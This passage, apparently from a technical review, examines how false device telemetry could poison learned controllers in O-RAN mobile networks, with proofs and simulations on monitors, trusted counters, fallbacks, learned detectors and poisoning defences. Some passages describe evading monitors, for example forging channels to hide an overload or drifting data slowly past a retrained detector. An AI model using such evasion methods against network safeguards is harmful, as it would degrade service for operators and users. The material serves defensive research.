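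Without altered firmware, those modems could add connections and traffic but not report a false RSRP. They are also easier to find because so many are in one place. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that information from a British mobile operator helped police locate several farms. Investigators in the Latvian case are examining whether whoever ran the farm changed the codes that identify devices to the network, which could make that kind of search harder.

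### No recorded case against an operator's model

None of the studies and news reports cited here describes a case in which false or staged device data misled a mobile operator's learned model. The closest real example is the Berlin handcart, which fooled a map service. The Secret Service warned that the New York equipment could disable cell towers, but that would be an overload attack, and its announcement does not describe one taking place.

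One likely reason is that the owners of these botnets and SIM farms already earn money from advertising fraud, rented internet connections and fake accounts, and it is hard to see who would pay them to spoil a coverage map. An extortionist or a hostile state might have other motives, but would probably find it simpler to overload a cell than to feed false data to the model that helps run it.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A false coverage hole looks much like a real one until an engineer visits the site, and an operator that found the cause would have little reason to publish it.

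## What a network can check without trusting its devices

A phone in a basement reports an RSRP of −120 dBm because that is what it receives. A phone in the street above, running altered firmware, can send the same value with the same position and time stamp. A detector that sees only these reports has to treat both phones alike. If a true history h₁ and a false history h₂ produce the same readings y, then any detector D gives

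D(y(h₁)) = D(y(h₂))

It therefore can't raise an alarm on the false history without also raising one on the true history. More training data or a larger model doesn't help. The network needs a reading that differs between the two cases, taken somewhere the attacker can't reach.

Al-Eryani works out how many such readings are enough to keep cells from overloading while a learned model controls how load moves between them.

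### A learned controller with a safe fallback

Engineers can't verify in advance everything that a large learned controller might do. Runtime assurance, developed mainly for aircraft and autonomous vehicles, avoids this problem by adding a fallback controller small enough to verify and a simple monitor that tracks the load and switches control to the fallback before any cell overloads. The fallback must be able to move more load per step than the learned controller, or it couldn't undo that controller's changes.

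The model describes each cell's load as a deviation from its target, where 0 is the target and 1 is overload. If x(k) lists the deviations of all cells at step k, then

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k) + a(k)

In the first line, A describes how load persists and spreads to neighbouring cells, B·u(k) is the effect of the controller's action, and w(k) is any outside disturbance. The second line gives the readings that reach the monitor, one for each measurement channel. C specifies what each channel measures, v(k) is noise and a(k) is whatever the attacker adds.

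The attacker can write any value into a fixed set of up to q channels and can also influence what the learned controller does, for example by poisoning its training data. This is a strong attacker. Each channel is a load estimate for a whole cell, based on reports from many handsets, so corrupting even one may require controlling a large share of that cell's devices.

Safety proofs for network controllers often assume that the monitor's information is correct. For instance, *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) proves that a certified controller keeps data queues within safe limits if the state used for certification is valid. Al-Eryani asks under what conditions a monitor can still determine the state when some of its readings are false.

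### Why the limit is twice the number of false channels

A system is observable if its readings over a period of time, together with knowledge of how it behaves, are enough to work out its state. The monitor doesn't need a reading from every cell. If cell 2 sheds load and some of it arrives in cell 3, the monitor can also infer something about cell 2 from a counter in cell 3.

The main theorem assumes no measurement noise and a monitor that leaves the learned controller alone until the load has actually passed a set trigger level. Such a monitor can prevent every overload if and only if the remaining readings still determine the state after any 2q channels are removed. The theorem needs the restriction on when the monitor can step in, because a monitor that switched to the fallback at the slightest doubt could always be safe.

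An example shows where the 2 comes from. Six cells form a ring, and each has one load estimate that comes from its devices. Cells 3 and 6, on opposite sides of the ring, also have trusted counters, which the base station computes itself. That makes eight channels. Suppose cells 1 and 2 are overloaded while cells 4 and 5 are equally far below their targets, and the attacker controls the device-derived channels of cells 1 and 2:

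| Cell | True load | Device-derived reading | Trusted counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 0 (false) | None |
| 2 | +1.2 | 0 (false) | None |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −1.2 | None |
| 5 | −1.2 | −1.2 | None |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If up to two channels may be false, two explanations fit the monitor's readings. Either cells 1 and 2 are overloaded and their readings are false, or every cell is at its target and the readings from cells 4 and 5 are false. The attacker never touched cells 4 and 5, but their correct readings now look like the attack. The two situations would produce different readings on four channels, so the attacker needs to falsify only two of them to make both explanations fit. If the attacker controlled only one channel, the second explanation would require three false readings and the monitor could rule it out.

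Waiting for more readings doesn't help either. Cell 3 has an overloaded neighbour on one side and an equally underloaded one on the other, so their effects on it cancel out. The same is true of cell 6. The pattern can grow without ever showing up on the two counters. (The loads of 1.2 are made up for illustration, but the paper's own attack also hides in four device-derived channels of a six-cell ring with two counters.)

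### Trusted counters and where to put them

The ring tolerates one corrupted channel when its two counters are as far apart as possible, and two when they are adjacent. In the example, moving the counter from cell 6 to cell 2 would reveal the overload there. Every cell could then be at its target only if three channels were false, so the monitor could reject that explanation.

In this network, spreading the two counters out puts both of them in cells where the hidden pattern is zero. Al-Eryani warns against concluding that adjacent counters are always better, since spreading them out could work better in another network. The operator has to choose a set of cells such that every possible hidden pattern is nonzero in at least one of them. Finding the smallest such set is a minimum hitting set problem, which is hard to solve exactly for large networks. A simple method that adds the most useful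 counter at each step found the best answer in all five networks tested in the paper.

These limits allow for any channel to be false, including the counters. But an attacker who controls only phones can't write to a counter inside a base station. Taking this into account changes the result abruptly:

| Trusted counters | Tolerable false channels if any could be false | Tolerable false channels if only device-derived ones could be |
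|---|---|---|
| 2, far apart | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

The monitor can work out all six loads from three counters alone, so it can discard every device-derived reading. The improvement from one to six is abrupt because, once the trusted readings are sufficient, it doesn't matter how many of the others are false.

By the same reasoning, two adjacent counters should be enough on this ring, because no hidden pattern is zero in two neighbouring cells. The paper's placement calculation also gives two adjacent counters, although its table doesn't include that case.

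The condition may be easier to meet in practice than the example suggests, because an operator could pass the monitor a resource-block count from every cell. Coverage maps are still harder to check, because load counters can't verify them.

An operator can also raise the number of false channels the monitor can tolerate by narrowing what it has to protect. On the ring with two distant counters, this limit rises from one to two if the monitor protects only one cell, and to three if it protects only the total load. Across 32 simulated networks, protecting only the total load raised the limit in 78% of cases, and protecting only individual cells raised it in 56%. Neither helped in networks where the cells formed a one-way chain.

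However, the higher number for total load comes with weaker protection. In the example, cells 1 and 2 are overloaded but the total is exactly on target, so a monitor of the total would not detect the overload. This option is better suited to an energy-saving function based on the total for the whole area than to one that has to keep each cell usable.

### Five monitors and one attack

Al-Eryani simulated the attack on the ring with two distant counters, where the attacker controlled two channels and so exceeded the limit. Five monitors received the same readings:

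| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation (overload at 1) | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one explanation, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits one state to all readings as if none were false | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switches whenever the possible explanations disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches when the worst possible explanation passes the trigger | 0.580 | Step 13 |
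| The same, but using the state at the start of its observation window | 18.5 | Step 18, after overload at step 16 |

The first monitor's estimate of the load fell steadily while the true load rose above the safe range. A load of 52.9 has no physical meaning, since a linear model doesn't limit load, but it shows that nothing stopped the growth.

The fourth monitor, which Al-Eryani calls set-valued, is the best of the five in theory. It lists every state that fits the readings with at most q false channels and acts on the worst of them. Without noise, the true state is always on the list, so the monitor can't miss an overload. It let the learned controller run for eight more steps than the more cautious third monitor did. The fifth monitor used the same method but failed because it acted on an estimate a few steps old.

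The simple method in the second row also kept the cells safe, and even switched one step later than the set-valued monitor. Al-Eryani describes the simple method as current practice but advises against it. The attack was built to fool a monitor that accepts a single chosen explanation, so one success against it doesn't guarantee that the method is safe. But the result suggests that a theoretical attack on one monitor may not work against another.

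Even against all the monitors that stayed safe, the attacker can force the network into its fallback at will by pushing the load towards the trigger. Users still get service, but the operator loses any energy savings or extra capacity the learned controller provided. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to deprive the operator of its model.

### Noise and other conditions

Real readings contain noise, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to them. Al-Eryani therefore proves a second version for the set-valued monitor. Safety holds as long as the noise stays within a known limit v̄, but the monitor avoids needless interruptions only if

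γ ≥ 2v̄ / (τ − τ₀)

The margin γ measures how strongly the least visible dangerous load pattern shows up after 2q channels are removed. The monitor switches to the fallback at the trigger τ, and the operator wants the learned controller to run undisturbed up to a load of τ₀. In the paper's example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the combined noise over the observation window can be at most about 0.046, or 4.6% of the distance from target to overload. With more noise, the cells remain safe, but fluctuations in honest data can trigger the fallback. If the pattern is completely invisible, γ is zero and more precise measurements don't help.

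The operator and the attacker both need an accurate model of how load spreads. An operator has to estimate A and C from past data, and in one test a 0.14% error in the estimate made the ring seem to tolerate three false channels instead of one. The ring's hidden pattern depends on exact symmetry, so a tiny error makes it look faintly visible. Treating any margin below 0.001 as zero restored the right answer. An attacker with an imperfect model leaves traces in channels that should show nothing. A 1% error in the attacker's model exposed the attack in 92% of random trials, and a 0.5% error exposed it in 76%.

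Several other assumptions limit the results:

- **The network is linear and small.** Real cells block new connections when they are full, which a linear model leaves out, and most of the numbers come from the six-cell ring. A faster method checked a 500-cell network in about three minutes, but that only determines how many false channels the network tolerates. The method that actually reconstructs the state is still too slow for near-real-time control.
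- **The false channels stay the same.** An attacker with phones in many cells could falsify one group of readings now and another a minute later. Al-Eryani notes that such rotation defeats some arrangements that withstand a fixed attacker.
- **The controller can create the hidden pattern.** When it could act directly on only one or two of the six cells, it couldn't produce the pattern that the attack needs. The attack then fails, although the monitor would be unable to see the pattern if something else caused it.

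The general argument about indistinguishable histories doesn't depend on these details, but the numbers do, so an operator can't apply the ring's figure of three counters to a city.

### Load that is real

The theorem doesn't concern the truthful adversary, who leaves a(k) at zero and changes x(k) instead.

Al-Eryani tested this case separately in a simulation with individual connections and cells that block callers when full. The attacker's devices offered extra traffic in one cell. The system kept the load safe with up to two additional sessions per period, but not with five. The monitor switched correctly in both cases, so a better detector would not have helped. With five sessions, the fallback couldn't move load away fast enough, and the remedy is more capacity or a limit on new connections.

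In a middle case between forged readings and real load, a base station correctly averages reports that an attacker has skewed. The attacker can shift the average but can't set it freely. Al-Eryani calculates that the example network still works if the attacker can shift every device-derived reading by up to 0.1288, but fails at a shift of 1.

This lets an operator measure what a cap on each device's influence achieves. Suppose a cell's reading is the average of 100 devices' reports, and the network limits each report so that one device can change the average by at most 0.01. At least thirteen devices in the cell would have to collude to exceed the tolerance. These numbers are illustrative, but an operator could do the same calculation for its own cells before deploying a model.

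### Learned detectors of false telemetry

Many attacks leave a trace that a learned detector may find. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM network to recognise false performance indicators before they reach an xApp. They used a commercial emulator with 50 devices and three base stations. Every second for three hours, they recorded each device's data rate, number of resource blocks and number of packets, for both uplink and downlink.

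For randomly chosen devices and periods, the researchers replaced the real values with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution. They fitted the distribution to the device's own data, then raised its mean and covariance by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The detector found 62% of the false data when the factor was small and it examined a short sequence of records, and 99% when the factor was large and the sequence long. The researchers expect smaller changes to do less damage, though they are harder to detect.

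These rates are weak evidence about attacks from phones, because the attacker in the study controls a base station or intercepts its messages to the RIC. The network measures all six values itself, so a phone can't forge them.

The detector may also have had an easier task than the factors suggest. Real traffic has pauses and bursts that carry over from one second to the next, and values drawn at random from a normal distribution probably lack them. An attacker who multiplied each real value by 1.2 would preserve these patterns and might be harder to detect. The researchers changed values at random and did not test an attacker who adapted to the detector.

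An attacker could adapt by changing the data gradually. A value raised by 1% a day would reach 1.2 times its original level in 19 days, and if the operator regularly retrained the detector on recent data, it would be retrained to treat each small step as normal. In a follow-up, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025), Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues ran such a detector as an xApp alongside a filter for malicious messages and a check that other xApps were running unaltered code. They acknowledge that the detector may overlook slow, stealthy poisoning.

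Few published defences address groups of compromised phones directly. A survey by Mayhoub and colleagues describes one, a 2025 design by Megarry and coauthors against botnets that report false device metrics. One xApp estimates how risky each device is, a second looks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the network's response. The survey gives no detection rates for the design.

Language models can help with altered spelling, which is a different problem from false measurements. Dayaratne and colleagues crashed conventional detectors with lookalike letters. In a preliminary analysis, they found that detectors based on language models withstood the same trick and finished within O-RAN's time limits. A language model can recognise that a misspelled message means the same as the original, but this does not help it recognise that a correctly written −80 dBm should have been −110 dBm.

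Having several AI agents check one another fails if they all rely on the same false data. Al-Eryani simulated five agents that rated each other's reports for consistency. When one agent was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when an attacker falsified the readings that the agents relied on, each agent reasoned correctly from them and their reports agreed. No score fell below 0.48, even though the load went far past the safe limit. To detect such an attack, at least one agent would need access to a trusted counter.

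*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) raises a similar concern about detectors trained by federated learning, where Sybil participants could distort the shared assessment of risk without setting off the usual alerts. The review's countermeasures include watching for gradual changes in the data, testing a new model on a small part of the network first, and keeping the old one ready to restore. These precautions don't require the operator to know which devices sent false data. They limit the harm after a poisoned model is deployed, provided the operator notices that service has worsened.

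### What defences cost

A detector takes up some of the time available for a decision. The LSTM detector in *KPI Poisoning* took 40 to 50 milliseconds, and the full set of defences in the follow-up added less than 80 milliseconds with 500 devices. Both fit comfortably into a one-second control loop. Neither would fit into the fastest loops of the near-real-time RIC, which take 10 milliseconds, so an operator would have to either slow those loops down or let them act before the check was complete.

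False alarms add to the burden of checking. If 500 devices each sent one record per second and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the records, it would produce five false alarms a second, more than engineers could investigate. The network would have to respond automatically, and a fixed response, such as ignoring the flagged device, could hurt honest users.

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured the electricity used by a defence against poisoning called deep partition aggregation. It works in three steps:

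1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k groups.
2. A separate model trains on each group.
3. The models vote on every answer.

When each model is trained on a separate group of records, one false record can affect only one model. If 15 models vote 12 to 3, an attacker has to change at least five votes to reverse the result, which requires false records in at least five groups.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, not on network data. With 15 groups, accuracy stayed around 80% even when 40% of the training data was poisoned. The attack's success rate at causing the errors it aimed for stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% at the highest poisoning rate. Using 500 groups instead of 15 increased energy use by more than 10%, or over 200 watt-hours, which is roughly enough to boil two litres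 of water.

Both runs used the defence, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of adding it. The experiment does show that a stronger setting can use more energy and reduce accuracy, and an operator that retrains many models every night would face both effects each time. With 500 groups, accuracy fell to about 50%, so it is hard to see why an operator would choose that setting. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use.

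A phone can supply thousands of records, so it can reach every group if the rule sorts records one by one. To suit mobile data, the method would need to sort them by subscriber instead, which would confine each identity to a single model. An attacker with 50 identities could still reach nearly all of 15 groups, so the defence works best against a few devices that send a lot of data.

### What the standards ask for

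The O-RAN security requirements now list prevention of data poisoning as a mandatory measure for machine learning. Other mandatory measures include secure sourcing and cleaning of data, adversarial training and general model robustness. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), the industry body that writes the O-RAN specifications, summarises these requirements (version 14.0, dated February 2026) in its latest security update. The update leaves the details to the specification and doesn't state how much false data a model should be able to withstand.

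The requirements for connections are more concrete. Base stations and the near-real-time RIC must protect their link with IPsec, which encrypts messages and detects tampering. An earlier update from O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) reports a new rule that the near-real-time RIC must validate the input it receives over this link. This validation can reject a malformed message or an impossible value, but not a plausible RSRP value that a phone has falsified.

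The O-RAN ALLIANCE polled operators in early 2025, and none of the six security priorities that resulted concerns whether the data that models learn from is true. They cover encryption, the link to the radio units, product certification, access control, cloud security and digital certificates. Al-Eryani found that the working group's study of zero trust, the principle of verifying every access to a system, doesn't contain the words "measurement" or "fallback".

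3GPP's draft study *TR 33.877 V0.4.0* (November 2022) listed robustness against data poisoning as its second key issue for machine learning in the radio network. A key issue is a problem to examine, so it places no obligation on operators or manufacturers.

It would be more useful to require that each value be labelled with its original source. Mayhoub and colleagues recommend such labels, along with time stamps, for future data formats. An operator could then check whether a monitor can work with network-measured values alone. O-RAN's certification programme might eventually test for this, but its plans for 2026 cover the radio unit, the O-DU and the management system, and do not mention the near-real-time RIC, where xApps act on the data.
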